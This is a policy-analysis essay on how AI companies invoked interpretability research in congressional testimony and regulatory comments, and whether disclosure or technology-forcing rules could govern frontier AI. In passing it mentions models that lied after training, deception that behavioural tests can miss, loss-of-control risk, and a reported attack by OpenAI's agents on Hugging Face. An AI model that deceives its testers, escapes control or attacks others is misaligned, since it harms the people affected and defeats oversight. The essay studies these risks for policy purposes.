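Kaplan used interpretability to support one argument, that Anthropic needed to build frontier models itself. He wrote that the most serious dangers might appear only in systems near human level, so safety researchers had to work with large models. In a footnote he listed interpretability among the kinds of research that required Anthropic to develop such systems internally. Amodei had argued similarly in July, when he addressed why anyone who feared AI would build it. He wrote that being at the frontier put Anthropic in a strong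 position to develop safety techniques like those he had listed.

This argument is open to dispute, because researchers elsewhere can study the internals of openly published models, though those may lag behind the strongest private ones. Even if Kaplan was right that researchers need a frontier model, it doesn't follow that the company holding it should face lighter rules.

### OpenAI and IBM in May 2023

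Sam Altman appeared before the same subcommittee for OpenAI on 16 May 2023. His written testimony, reproduced in Digital Watch's *Oversight of AI* (2023), doesn't mention interpretability. He described AI models as "large-scale statistical prediction machines" and based his assurances on their behaviour. He said that OpenAI had spent more than six months testing and improving GPT-4 and had invited outside experts to look for faults, and that the model refused requests for disallowed content more than 99% of the time. Altman believed that the benefits of OpenAI's released tools "vastly outweigh the risks".

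Altman nevertheless asked for substantial regulation. He wanted companies to test their most powerful models before release, to use outside testers as well as their own, and to publish the results. He suggested that the government consider requiring a licence or registration to develop and release models above a certain level of capability. He also wanted safety standards to change as the technology did. His proposals were at least as strict as those Amodei made two months later, but Altman did not suggest that a tool might one day explain what the models were doing.

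Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, asked for lighter rules at the May hearing, urging Congress to regulate particular uses of AI, not the underlying technology. She saw no need for the six-month pause that some experts wanted, because "these systems are within our control today". But she asked for some mandatory disclosure, including technical information about a model's development and performance.

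Montgomery's testimony for IBM, which is not usually counted among the frontier companies, fits the reassurance reading better than anything Amodei, Kaplan or Altman submitted that year, since she told senators that the technology was under control and asked them not to regulate it directly. Her written testimony doesn't mention interpretability either. An executive who wants to calm a committee can claim to be in control already, which is more reassuring than a research result that may arrive "someday".

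### The Security Council in September 2026

Amodei and Altman briefed the United Nations Security Council on 23 September 2026, the same month Amodei called for slower AI development. The Council is not a legislature, but its members' governments can regulate AI at home. According to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026), Amodei named two main dangers, misuse of models and loss of control over them. He proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. He also wanted common global standards for testing models, and evaluation systems that kept up with the technology. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) added that he asked for better verification and for international reporting of serious safety incidents.

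dpa-AFX reported no remark about interpretability from either man. The subject would have fitted Amodei's request well. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* quoted him as wanting standards for testing "loss of control risks", a danger for which he had thought behavioural evidence especially unreliable in 2025.

Mint's *AI at UNGA 2026* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic would "slow down as much as necessary" to make sure that each technology it released was actually safe. This is closer to a commitment than anything in the 2025 essay. But Anthropic would decide how much slowing was necessary, and it can keep the promise only if it can tell whether a model is safe. Amodei also told the Council that managing the risks was bigger than any one company, so he wasn't offering the promise as a substitute for outside rules.

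Altman warned that AI systems might "make decisions that people no longer understand or control". Mint also reported him saying that "we could lose control of the future to AI". He wanted democratic governments to shape the most important decisions. He worried that people might understand AI less as the systems improved, whereas Amodei, in his 2025 essay, looked forward to people understanding it better.

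Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents had attacked that summer, asked for more transparency in AI, by which he meant better standards for monitoring and disclosing incidents. In 2023, Klobuchar had wanted companies to share data, and Amodei had answered by discussing research into a model's internals. Legislators can easily confuse these meanings of "transparency", even though a company could report every accident promptly without knowing why any of them happened.

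The governments disagreed about what to do. Hürriyet Daily News reported that Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said technology companies could not be left to protect the public, while China's ambassador called for stronger regulatory frameworks. The American representative, Michael Kratsios, opposed a global regulator and preferred that governments develop their own expertise. As reported, he objected to who would oversee AI and didn't claim that science would soon make oversight unnecessary. His objection matched President Trump's remarks to the General Assembly a day earlier, when Trump rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

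According to Yeni Şafak, Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who had also testified with Amodei in 2023, advised governments not to accept the companies' claim that they are trapped in a race, because the race resulted from their own choices. This criticism is also relevant to Anthropic's 2023 case for building frontier models. Amodei had told the Senate that if the United States gave up the technology, it would hand the power to adversaries. If companies can choose to race less, the need to do safety research at the frontier becomes a weaker reason for advancing the frontier.

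### Whether interpretability supports the requests

| Speaker and date | Claim about interpretability | Does it carry a date? | Regulation requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, 16 May 2023 (written) | None | No claim | Licensing or registration of the most capable models; testing before release; published results |
| Amodei, 25 July 2023 (written) | Anthropic has done "foundational works"; the research should "someday help with long-term risks" | No | A testing and auditing regime, with tests that Congress could make compulsory before release; security standards; funds for measurement |
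| Amodei, 25 July 2023 (spoken) | Anthropic's research looks inside AI systems to see why they make their decisions | No | The same regime, plus recalls and incident reporting |
| Kaplan, 6 December 2023 (written) | It "may eventually" allow a "code review"; very difficult but tractable | No | No particular law; the RSP as a prototype for possible regulation |
| Amodei, 23 September 2026 (press accounts) | None reported | No claim | A ban on AI-made biological weapons; common testing standards; verification; incident reporting |
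| Altman, 23 September 2026 (press accounts) | None reported | No claim | International cooperation, with democratic governments shaping the main decisions |

Amodei's written testimony mentions interpretability twice, but neither his three recommendations nor his reasons for them depend on it. Kaplan's proposal to treat the RSP as a prototype does not depend on it either. In his 2025 essay, by contrast, Amodei tied his policy request to the promise of interpretability by presenting light-touch rules as a way to help it win its race with model intelligence.

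The 2023 documents mention interpretability mainly to describe the company and help justify its decision to build frontier models. Amodei asked for rules that might slow his own business, and did not use interpretability to argue for lighter ones. He and Kaplan also kept the cautions that a candid researcher would include ("someday", "eventually", "very difficult"). Listing safety research still makes a company look responsible, which may make senators more willing to listen to it when they write the rules, but the transcript offers no way to measure that effect.

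This judgement rests on very few documents. The three written statements from Anthropic and OpenAI date from 2023, before the 2027 goal existed, so they could not have repeated it. Even if six in ten such statements contained a dated promise about interpretability, three chosen at random would all lack one about 6% of the time (0.4³), and these three are not a random sample. The evidence for the 2026 briefing is press coverage, and a reporter with limited space will keep a warning about humanity's future and drop a sentence about research methods.

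The judgement also covers only Anthropic and OpenAI among the frontier companies, and leaves out what executives of Google and Microsoft told legislators. It does not cover congressional testimony between 2024 and 2026, when Anthropic had more results to show and, from April 2025, a 2027 goal to cite. A single transcript from that period in which an executive cited the goal as a reason to delay a law would outweigh all three statements from 2023.

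## What companies have written to regulators

In June 2023, Anthropic based a policy request on interpretability in a written comment to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on communications policy. The agency had asked what measures, voluntary or legally binding, could give outsiders reliable evidence that AI systems are safe, lawful and effective. NTIA (2023) counted roughly 1,447 replies. Amodei and Kaplan also described interpretability to the Senate that year, but they did not base any policy request on it.

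### Anthropic's case against a mandate

Most of the 21 pages that Anthropic sent concern evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do and how it behaves. Anthropic discussed interpretability mainly in answer to a question on ways to inform people about how AI tools work. It listed evaluations and model cards (short descriptions of a model's purpose, limits and performance) as near-term methods, and mechanistic interpretability, which means reverse-engineering a model, as a longer-term one. Anthropic wrote that such work "could eventually" help developers catch safety problems before release, address deception and find abilities they did not know the model had. It claimed to lead this research and added that "the challenge remains unsolved".

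Anthropic asked for government grants for interpretability "without yet mandating fully interpretable systems". It gave three reasons against a mandate at that point: no developer could comply, nobody knew how long it would take to make large models fully interpretable, and "we do not yet know how to measure interpretability". Without a way to measure it, a regulator could not have told which models met the standard.

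The measurement problem also affects the 2027 goal. In June 2023 Anthropic told NTIA that the timeline for fully interpretable models was unclear, and 22 months later Amodei set a goal for 2027. The two statements are compatible, since his goal doesn't require fully interpretable models, but he didn't supply the kind of measure that Anthropic had told NTIA was missing.

Anthropic wrote that it might be reasonable, in the future, for the law to demand that models above a certain capability level meet "certain performance and explainability requirements", and that this could encourage companies to invest more in interpretability. Stuart Russell made a stronger version of this argument to the Senate the following month. However, a rule that nobody can obey might stop development instead of speeding up the research.

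Anthropic also warned governments to be wary of "explanations" that lack "real and measurable insight" into a model. Claude later gave such an explanation when it claimed to have carried the one in adding 36 and 59, which was plausible but wrong. That claim would have satisfied a law that merely required models to explain their answers. Google had been more welcoming of explanations in its October 2020 comments on a draft report about explainable AI by NIST, the federal measurement agency (Google, 2020). It supported the draft's focus on trust as a way to promote AI adoption, and thought explainability could play an important role in building that trust. An explanation can build trust without being accurate, so Anthropic's caution seems the more useful advice for a regulator.

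Outside auditors can run behavioural tests without access to a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In a later answer in its comment, Anthropic thought it plausible that future tests of interpretability would require that access. But it wrote that it could not keep its weights secure if external companies regularly used them, and anyone who stole the weights would have the model. It suggested that companies and auditors exchange staff as a partial solution. Amodei's September 2026 proposal for embedded evaluators is similar, but in 2023 Anthropic wanted staff to move in both directions.

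### The duties Anthropic accepted

In the same comment, Anthropic supported several duties that the law would impose on companies like itself:

| Duty | What Anthropic proposed | Limits it attached |
|---|---|---|
| External red teaming | Outsiders must try to provoke bad behaviour before a developer releases an advanced system | Good outside testers should exist first, since almost all the talent worked at AI companies |
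| Registration of large training runs | Developers must give their own government details, including a safety plan, before training starts | The register stays confidential, with legal protection against disclosure |
| Disclosure of evaluations | Companies that deploy AI must disclose their test methods and results | They need not publish anything that would reveal trade secrets or confidential information |
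| Halting deployment | A developer must hold back a model that exceeds a risk threshold without adequate safeguards, and tell regulators | Researchers must first work out where the threshold lies |

Anthropic suggested a registration threshold of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A computing cluster that performs 10¹⁹ useful operations a second would take about 116 days to reach it. Anthropic considered the operation count a rough stand-in for capability and wanted governments to replace it once they had better tests.

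It also recommended stringent standards for secure software, and suggested that carefully designed liability laws could penalise companies for failing to look for risks and disclose them. But it opposed making developers liable for every harm their models cause, and asked policymakers not to set static standards while the science of testing was developing.

These proposals go well beyond the light-touch rules that Amodei later requested in 2025. Anthropic argued against one duty because interpretability was immature, and no company could have met that duty at the time. It still supported the other duties. However, the more demanding proposals depended on testers and thresholds that did not yet exist. A government could have introduced registration and disclosure soonest.

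Anthropic softened the comment's language in *Charting a path to AI accountability*, a web summary for the general public. The heading about not yet mandating interpretable systems became "Advance interpretability research", and "Require pre-registration" became "Establish pre-registration". This looks like ordinary editing, since Anthropic toned down both an objection to regulation and a request for it, and kept the details underneath.

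### OpenAI and Google before the same agency

OpenAI's *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023) contains nothing about interpretability. OpenAI described its system cards (the reports it publishes on new systems), red teaming, automated tests and rules for users. It also supported registration and licensing for future generations of the most capable models, as Altman had in the Senate the month before. Under this proposal, a company might have to assess a model's risks and adopt state-of-the-art safeguards to keep its licence. OpenAI thought licensing the firms that supply computing power could help enforce these requirements.

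OpenAI asked for at least one stricter rule than Anthropic did. It proposed licensing, which is stricter than Anthropic's confidential register because a government can refuse or withdraw a licence.

Google preferred to divide AI oversight among existing regulators. It told NTIA that it supported a "hub-and-spoke approach", with a central agency such as NIST at the hub, according to *Google Comes Out Against a 'Department of A.I.'* in the libertarian magazine Reason. The magazine considered this much better than the licensing that executives at OpenAI and Microsoft had suggested. This disagreement was about which institutions should oversee AI and did not depend on interpretability research.

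### The Action Plan submissions of March 2025

In early 2025 the White House, under a new administration, invited comments on an AI Action Plan. According to NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, the plan would sustain America's "AI dominance" and keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering private companies. NITRD published 10,068 responses. Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025) described a government moving from a risk-averse approach to "full-throttle acceleration".

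Anthropic (2025) replied on 6 March, seven weeks before Amodei published *The Urgency of Interpretability*. It called itself a developer of "reliable, interpretable, and steerable" AI systems, and did not mention interpretability again in ten pages. Its requests fell into six areas:

- **Security testing.** Anthropic wanted the government to build the capacity to test any powerful model, foreign or domestic, for uses in biological weapons and cyberattacks. It asked the administration to preserve the AI Safety Institute, the federal body that had been running such tests with companies.
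- **Export controls.** It wanted tighter limits on sales of advanced chips, including the H20, a chip designed for sale to China, and agreements with other countries to prevent smuggling.
- **Security at AI companies.** It proposed sharing intelligence about threats, speeding up security clearances and setting new standards for protecting model weights.
- **Energy.** It suggested building 50 gigawatts of additional power for the AI industry by 2027.
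- **Government use of AI.** It wanted agencies to find every task in which federal employees process text, images, audio or video, and add AI to it.
- **Economic data.** It asked for new questions in official surveys to track how AI affects work and the economy.

The submission's target for 2027 concerns electricity. Anthropic also used the phrase "country of geniuses", which Amodei would use in his April essay, and gave the same early date for such systems, late 2026 or 2027. Amodei used this forecast to warn about how little developers understand their models, while Anthropic used it to support requests about security and prosperity.

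Anthropic told the White House that export controls would help the United States keep a durable lead over its adversaries. In the essay, Amodei also defended them as a way to give interpretability more time before the most powerful systems arrive.

Anthropic still supported some binding rules. It wrote that developers should "be required" to test for critical national security risks if there was evidence that AI posed them, but it said the government first needed the capacity to gather and weigh that evidence. This resembles the 2023 argument for delay, except that the reason was now the government's lack of expertise rather than the immaturity of interpretability. Anthropic asked the administration only to find ways to "encourage" companies to share more about their testing and security, whereas in 2023 it had wanted them to be legally required to disclose their evaluations.

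OpenAI's position changed more sharply. The company had supported licences in 2023, but OpenAI (2025) proposed a partnership with the federal government on a "purely voluntary and optional basis". Companies that took part would receive protection from liability, including preemption, by which federal law would override state rules on the security of frontier models. OpenAI acknowledged that preemption would require an act of Congress. It also complained of 781 AI bills in the states and argued that these laws would burden American companies more than Chinese ones.

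Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) also asked for preemption. Google wrote that policymakers had given "disproportionate attention to the risks" of AI. It wanted NIST to create voluntary tests for major risks, and opposed disclosure laws that might reveal trade secrets or show attackers how to get around safeguards. It accepted narrow tests by a developer's home government if other countries recognised the results.

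OpenAI and Google both asked for lighter regulation without mentioning interpretability. They cited competition with China, the burden of conflicting state laws and the benefits of innovation. Just Security compared submissions from companies, think tanks and trade groups and found that they converged on energy, preemption, export controls, adoption, national security and copyright.

### What the omission suggests

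When Anthropic wrote in March 2025 to the office that would draft national AI policy, it did not say that reliable tools for inspecting models were on their way. This omission is some evidence against the view that Anthropic used interpretability mainly to ward off regulation. The evidence is limited, however, because the officials already wanted to remove burdensome requirements, so Anthropic had little to gain from reassuring them. It might still have made the promise to a more sceptical government.

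The omission also does not fit well with the view that interpretability was a serious research target. A group that saw itself in a race with model intelligence might be expected to ask the government for money, as Anthropic had in 2023. The omission fits least well with the view that Anthropic wanted everyone to hear its warning about interpretability. The company warned the White House about weapons, cyberattacks and theft, but not about its own ignorance of how its models work.

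The dangers Anthropic chose to discuss may be part of the explanation. Behavioural tests can reveal a good deal about whether a model would help build a biological weapon, but much less about deception, where interpretability is most valuable. Anthropic listed deception among the critical risks in 2023 but left it out of the 2025 submission, so it had less reason to bring up interpretability.

Another, innocent explanation is that companies write for the administration in office. The White House asked how to secure American dominance, and Anthropic responded with proposals on chips, power stations and security. A company with ten pages might reasonably use them for requests that officials were likely to grant. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* later noted that many of the published plan's recommendations reflected Anthropic's own.

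Events soon after the essay support this explanation. At the end of April, the same federal offices asked for advice on a national plan for AI research in a Federal Register notice (2025). Washington Technology's *Industry calls for more research funding, public-private partnerships* (2025) reported that Anthropic's leading request was now for federal research funding, particularly for mechanistic interpretability and the use of AI in scientific discovery. The company wrote that interpretability should not be "confined to the private sector" and that government investment would help "build the foundations for responsible governance" of increasingly powerful systems.

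Anthropic raised interpretability when the government asked about research, but not when it asked about dominance. The administration had recently cancelled many research grants, so Anthropic wasn't just telling officials what they wanted to hear when it made this request. Amodei's essay came out between the two submissions and may have changed the company's priorities, so the timing doesn't show whether the new question or the essay led Anthropic to raise interpretability.

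Anthropic presented interpretability there as groundwork for governing AI. Washington Technology reported that IBM, commenting on the same plan, listed explainability among the weaknesses of transformers, the type of network behind most chatbots, and asked the government to fund research into alternatives. IBM also urged policymakers to keep third-party audits out of AI standards, saying audits could slow development.

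All of these comments went to the US federal government, and companies may have told other regulators something different. In early 2025 the European Union was drafting a code of practice to help developers of general-purpose AI comply with its AI Act, and a working group in California was studying how the state should govern frontier models. Both were considering what companies should have to do. A company hoping to weaken a requirement by pointing to future tools had more reason to try in Brussels or Sacramento than in Washington, where the administration was already looking for rules to remove.

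### What researchers ask for

Four interpretability researchers showed in their submission that the subject could be made to fit the Action Plan. *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security* (Bau, McGrath and colleagues, 2025) argued that the companies that learn to understand AI will eventually beat those that merely build it. It compared America's closed AI companies to AOL, which once controlled many people's access to the internet but lost out to firms that made the web's contents easier to find and use. This slightly weakens the innocent explanation, because Anthropic could have made a similar case in a paragraph even if the administration cared mostly about dominance.

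Bau and colleagues recommended sustained funding for interpretability research, a working group at NIST to set technical standards, and computing power that federal agencies would reserve for researchers who study the insides of AI systems.

Their main criticism was the lack of access to American models. Most US companies let outsiders send text to a model and read the reply, but not observe the computation in between. Researchers who wanted to study "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, therefore concentrated on DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI's reasoning models came earlier and, in the researchers' view, were better, but outsiders could not look inside them. As a result, they wrote, Chinese AI had taken the lead in the latest interpretability research.

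As a remedy, they proposed the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a system that Bau directs. A researcher writes a program that reads or changes a model's internal activity and sends it to the secure computers where the model runs. The program runs there, and the researcher gets back the results. The weights never leave those computers, and the company can monitor what each program does and limit how much data comes out.

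This design addresses a problem Anthropic described in 2023, when it wrote that giving outsiders access to model weights would endanger the weights' security. Anthropic was then building a similar service that would let an auditor retrain a model without handling its weights. NDIF would extend the idea to interpretability. It would reduce the risk of theft but not remove it, because a researcher who can examine a model's internal activity in detail learns more about the model than an ordinary customer does.

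Anthropic and the researchers both wanted public money for interpretability, but they differed on access to the most advanced models. In 2023 Anthropic asked for grants that would allow "meaningful work to be done on smaller models" outside the frontier companies. Such grants would cost Anthropic nothing and might give it useful results and future employees. Bau and colleagues wanted outsiders to be able to study the largest models too, which would require companies to give up some control. They did not ask Congress to require by law that models be interpretable, or to ban models that nobody understands. Since the researchers had no frontier model to protect, their caution about mandates makes Anthropic's look less self-serving.

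They did have other interests. Bau's project had been named as a candidate for the funding, McGrath was a founder of Goodfire, which sells interpretability research, and Schwettmann's non-profit, Transluce, audited models under contract. They also made bolder claims than Anthropic had made to any official. They wrote that, with the right tools, "no cognitive mystery is beyond reach", although they expected interpretability to take years longer than training AI. Such optimism can support a request for money as easily as one for lighter rules, so readers can't tell from a confident promise alone what the speaker wants from government.

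The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* recommends that federal agencies give priority to interpretable AI when they buy systems, in addition to proposing research funding and agreements between experts and government laboratories. Giving priority to interpretable systems would reward companies for progress without forbidding anything, and would give them a commercial reason to publish evidence of how well their tools work. But buyers would need a way to compare the interpretability of different models, and Anthropic said in 2023 that nobody knew how to do this.

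By 2026, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation were seeking views on a programme called AI Forge, according to the grants website Granted AI. The programme's three research areas were interpretability, control of AI systems and resistance to attack. The plan was for frontier companies to work with universities and with defence and intelligence agencies over several years. A company replying to the request could hardly leave out interpretability, and would have to decide how much of its own models to let the other members examine.

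## The argument from immature methods to light regulation

In 2023 Anthropic told NTIA that it was too early to require interpretable models, but it supported several other legal duties in the same document. Two years later, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei started from the same weakness in the research and asked governments for "light-touch rules". His argument has five steps:

1. Methods for inspecting the inside of a model are new and undeveloped.
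2. For that reason, "it's not even clear what a prospective law should ask companies to do".
3. Governments should therefore not make companies carry out such inspections, "at least at this stage".
4. If companies had to disclose their safety and security practices, including how they use interpretability before a release, they would learn from one another, and outsiders could see who was behaving less responsibly.
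5. Governments should therefore require disclosure and not inspection.

This is a strong argument against compulsory scans in April 2025, but it justifies disclosure alone only if governments must choose between disclosure and scans. They could also require behavioural tests by outsiders, license developers or make them liable for harm. Amodei doesn't deny this. He presents the rules as a way to encourage interpretability research and its use on frontier models, and a rule can do that well while doing little else to protect the public. The passage doesn't offer advice on regulating AI in general, though a legislator could misread it that way.

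### Buying time with export controls

Amodei separately asked for limits on the sale of advanced chips to China. He had long supported them as a way to keep democracies ahead, and in the essay he added that a lead could serve as a "security buffer". If American companies came close to building very powerful AI well before their Chinese rivals, they could "spend" part of the lead on improving interpretability before going further. He believed that well-enforced controls could provide a lead of one or two years. Without them, he expected both countries to reach very powerful AI at about the same time, and he thought neither could then risk slowing down.

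The buffer is too short by his own dates. If powerful AI arrived in 2027 and developers waited two years, they would use up the whole lead and only reach 2029, a year before the earliest date he gave for a reliable "MRI for AI". The gap would shrink or close if powerful AI arrived after 2027, and a scan that only partly worked would still be useful.

A lead also gives interpretability no extra time unless somebody slows down, and in his "freight train" footnote Amodei doubted that anybody would without compelling evidence of danger. He thought no such evidence existed yet and that it would most likely come from interpretability. This reasoning is nearly circular, because interpretability needs time, which requires a slowdown, which requires evidence that is supposed to come from interpretability. A crude early tool might break the circle by detecting a dangerous plan in one model. Evidence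 can also come from elsewhere, as in 2026, when the attack on Hugging Face helped persuade Amodei to call for a slower pace.

Legislation might break the circle too. A company that waits alone loses business to competitors, which is why Amodei compares slowing down to fighting the market. A law requiring every company in a country to wait would remove much of that disadvantage, though foreign rivals would remain. Amodei doesn't discuss this option in the footnote, and he may have thought it politically hopeless. His phrase "light-touch" describes only the requirements for AI companies. Export controls are coercive, and they restrict chip sellers and their Chinese customers.

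### Whether immaturity counts against the rule or the release

If the tools for inspecting a model don't work well, a government has a reason not to make companies use them, but also a reason to worry about the release of any model that only those tools could check. Amodei accepted both points and was "very concerned" about deploying very powerful systems without better interpretability. He based his request for light-touch rules only on the first point, although he hoped export controls would leave room to act on the second.

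Amodei's essay contains an example of a law that works the other way. He writes that in some fields the opacity of AI models is "literally a legal blocker" to using them, and mentions mortgage assessments, where the law requires lenders to be able to explain their decisions. Such a law doesn't specify a tool for examining a model, but it stops lenders from using one for this purpose until somebody can explain its decisions. It also gives AI companies a commercial reason to do interpretability research. Amodei told competitors in the essay that Anthropic would try to sell interpretability to industries that place a high value on explanations.

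Applying the same approach to every powerful model would be a much larger step. A lender without a language model can go back to older methods, while an AI company that can't release its main product may go out of business. The danger was also less clear in April 2025. Amodei knew of experiments in which models lied after somewhat artificial training, but he knew of no evidence that dangerous behaviour arose more naturally. He added in a footnote that interpretability was not the only way to reduce risk. A legislator could reasonably have decided that behavioural tests, monitoring and good security were enough for that year's models. That judgement becomes harder to defend as models get better at deceiving the people who test them.

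### Rules that run ahead of the technology

A law can also demand a result that nobody can yet achieve and let companies work out how. Gerard and Lave (2007), in *Experiments in technology forcing*, define technology forcing as a regulator's strategy of setting a standard that existing technology cannot meet. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2016) calls the US Clean Air Act of 1970 probably the most famous American example.

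Before 1970, federal limits on car exhaust had to match what was technically feasible. In *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, quoted the health secretary's 1967 complaint that "the state of the art has tended to meander along" until regulation gave it a pull. Live Science's *California declared war on smog in the 1970s* recounts that an engineer had invented a rudimentary catalytic converter, which turns exhaust gases into less harmful ones, by the late 1950s. Carmakers did not work seriously on it until Congress passed the 1970 act. The Justice Department had sued the four largest manufacturers in 1969 for conspiring to delay such devices.

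In the act, Congress ordered a cut of at least 90% in hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide emissions from new cars by the 1975 model year. It knew this was "drastic medicine" and let manufacturers ask the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for a one-year suspension if they had tried in good faith and the technology was not available.

Several carmakers asked for a suspension of the limits in 1972, and the EPA refused. It had data on 500 test vehicles, but only one car had met the limits, and nobody had driven any car the 50,000 miles for which it had to comply. The court sent the decision back to the EPA because it thought that wrongly refusing a suspension would do more harm than wrongly granting one, since the car industry was important to the economy.

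William Ruckelshaus, who ran the EPA, then granted the extra year. He explained in a ruling, reprinted in the Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (1973), that he feared fitting converters to every new car at once would cause shortages and defects. He therefore set national limits that most models could meet without converters, and stricter ones for California, about a tenth of the market, that would require converters on all passenger cars. Manufacturers would learn to mass-produce the devices for that market first.

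More delays followed, as the EPA's *Milestones* records:

| Date | Decision or outcome | Limits in grams per mile |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | Congress sets deadlines of 1975 for hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide and 1976 for nitrogen oxides | 0.41 for hydrocarbons, 3.4 for carbon monoxide, 0.4 for nitrogen oxides |
| 1973 | The EPA suspends the 1975 limits for a year | Interim limits of 1.5 for hydrocarbons and 15 for carbon monoxide (0.9 and 9.0 in California) |
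| 1974 | Congress delays the hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide limits until 1978 | New interim limits |
| 1977 | Congress delays hydrocarbons until 1980, and carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxides until 1981 | Nitrogen oxides relaxed to 1.0 |
| 1981 | New cars meet the amended standards for the first time | |

The carbon monoxide limit took effect six years late, and the final limit for nitrogen oxides was two and a half times the original. But manufacturers built the first generation of converters in 1975, the year of the original deadline, which greatly reduced emissions. According to the California Air Resources Board, the equipment was expensive but had only a minor effect on total car sales. The act seems to have sped up the technology even though Congress and the EPA kept postponing the deadline.

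It also left some room for competing methods. Honda and Toyo Kogyo planned to sell cars with new engines that needed no catalyst. But a tight deadline can narrow the choice even when the law names no device. In 1973, according to the Congressional Record, Senator William L. Scott wanted a two-year extension because he thought one year would not give the industry a choice of methods.

This is a single, famous case, so it is weak evidence of how often such laws succeed. Gerard and Lave compared it with the government's 1969 airbag mandate and argued that how regulators implement a policy strongly affects the resulting technology.

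### Where the comparison with exhaust fails

In June 1971, six months after the Clean Air Act amendments passed, the EPA prescribed a test that measured car exhaust emissions in grams per mile, so an engineer could tell whether a car had failed and by how much. Interpretability has no such unit, as Anthropic told NTIA in 2023, and Amodei set his 2027 goal without specifying a measure. If a law required companies to understand 90% of what a model does, nobody could tell whether they had complied.

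Even exhaust data needed interpretation, because manufacturers had used different test procedures and often failed to describe the cars or explain poor results. Ruckelshaus admitted that some of his adjustments would be controversial, but he and the manufacturers were at least arguing about the same quantity.

A legislature could choose something narrower to measure. For example, it could have an independent body plant hidden flaws in copies of a company's model and require the company to find a given share of them. This would give the law a number to enforce, but a company might find the required share and still miss flaws that arise by accident.

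The comparison has other weaknesses. Carmakers had a known device to improve, while nobody knows whether better versions of today's interpretability tools will catch deception in much stronger models. The government had also accused carmakers of holding the technology back, whereas Anthropic funds and publishes interpretability research, so it may need less pressure. Missed deadlines also have different consequences. Cars sold under the interim limits polluted more for a few years, but if regulators gave the same leeway to a model that might escape its developer's control, one bad release could matter more than how safe models were on average.

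Anthropic has since proposed a law that would require a result without setting a numerical test for it. Its Advanced AI Framework (Anthropic, 2026) would require the largest developers to test their best models for four catastrophic risks, including loss of control, and describe their methods. A qualified outsider would then make its own assessment. If either the developer or the outsider found a significant risk of catastrophic harm despite the safeguards in use, a government agency could seek fines or a ban on releasing further models. Interpretability might supply evidence for these assessments, but no developer would have to use it.

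The proposal addresses the objection that legislators could not specify what a law should require. The law would require an answer to whether the model is too dangerous, and evaluators would judge that answer. The result would therefore depend heavily on the evaluators, and Anthropic concedes that a mature group of independent ones "does not yet exist".

### What disclosure can and cannot check

In July 2025 Anthropic turned the essay's idea of disclosure into a policy proposal, *The need for transparency in Frontier AI*. Each of the largest developers would write and publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces serious risks, certify its own compliance and summarise its tests in a system card. It could remove sensitive information from these documents, but lying about compliance would be illegal. Axios described mandating or encouraging transparency as a "light-touch" approach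 and noted that the Trump administration was not interested in strict rules.

These duties would make some failures visible. Outsiders could see whether a company had a plan and whether it later weakened that plan. An employee who knew that the company had skipped a promised test could report a clear violation of the law. The leading developers were already publishing similar documents voluntarily, and the duties would prevent them from quietly stopping. Shortly before California's disclosure law took effect in January 2026, Anthropic wrote that the law would make "those types of transparency practices" mandatory, and that much of its compliance document had grown out of practices it had followed for years.

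Disclosure doesn't show whether a test works. Suppose a company promises to scan every model for deception, but its scan misses nine deceptive models out of ten. The company can still run the scan, then truthfully report a clean result and certify that it complied.

Comparisons between companies can mislead too. If one company finds 9 out of 10 easy flaws and another finds 5 out of 10 hard ones, the first will look more responsible, even though its tool may be worse. Amodei hoped that disclosure would start a "race to the top", in which companies compete to be safer. But when each company chooses its own test, the easiest way to look safer is to choose an easier test. Expert readers can correct for this if the company publishes enough detail, but companies have reasons to withhold it. Amodei also hoped to make interpretability a "unique advantage" for Anthropic, and a company with such an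 advantage has less reason to help competitors copy it.

A comparison also has no effect unless someone acts on it. In its report on AI accountability, NTIA wrote that companies must be able to assure others that their systems are trustworthy and must "face consequences when they are not". It added that trust depends partly on how well affected people, or their representatives, can question a system themselves.

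The history of exhaust limits suggests that a mandate can produce better disclosure than a disclosure rule. Since 1969 a legal settlement had forbidden carmakers to share research on emission controls, and nobody knew how far the technology had come. Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* describes how the EPA found out by holding hearings on whether to suspend the standards and by subpoenaing test data from manufacturers and suppliers. The EPA could compare the carmakers' results with those from its own test. Carmakers who wanted more time had to show what their technology could do, whereas an AI company that merely publishes a framework doesn't have to prove anything to get what it wants.

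By June 2026 Anthropic had accepted much of this criticism. It wrote in the Advanced AI Framework that "self-assessment is not enough". Under its proposal, outside evaluators would see the unredacted reports and publish their disagreements, including objections to the company's redactions. Anthropic also warned of "evaluator shopping", in which companies hire the least demanding evaluator, and suggested that highly rated evaluators could be assigned at random. Evaluators who can choose further tests can check a company much better than readers who see only the tests it chose.

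### The danger of fixing a poor method in law

The best defence of Amodei's position is that a premature mandate could do lasting harm, because interpretability methods go out of date quickly. If a law passed in April 2025 had required companies to map a model's circuits, they might still be putting money and researchers into those maps just to comply, even though leading research teams have moved on to more practical work.

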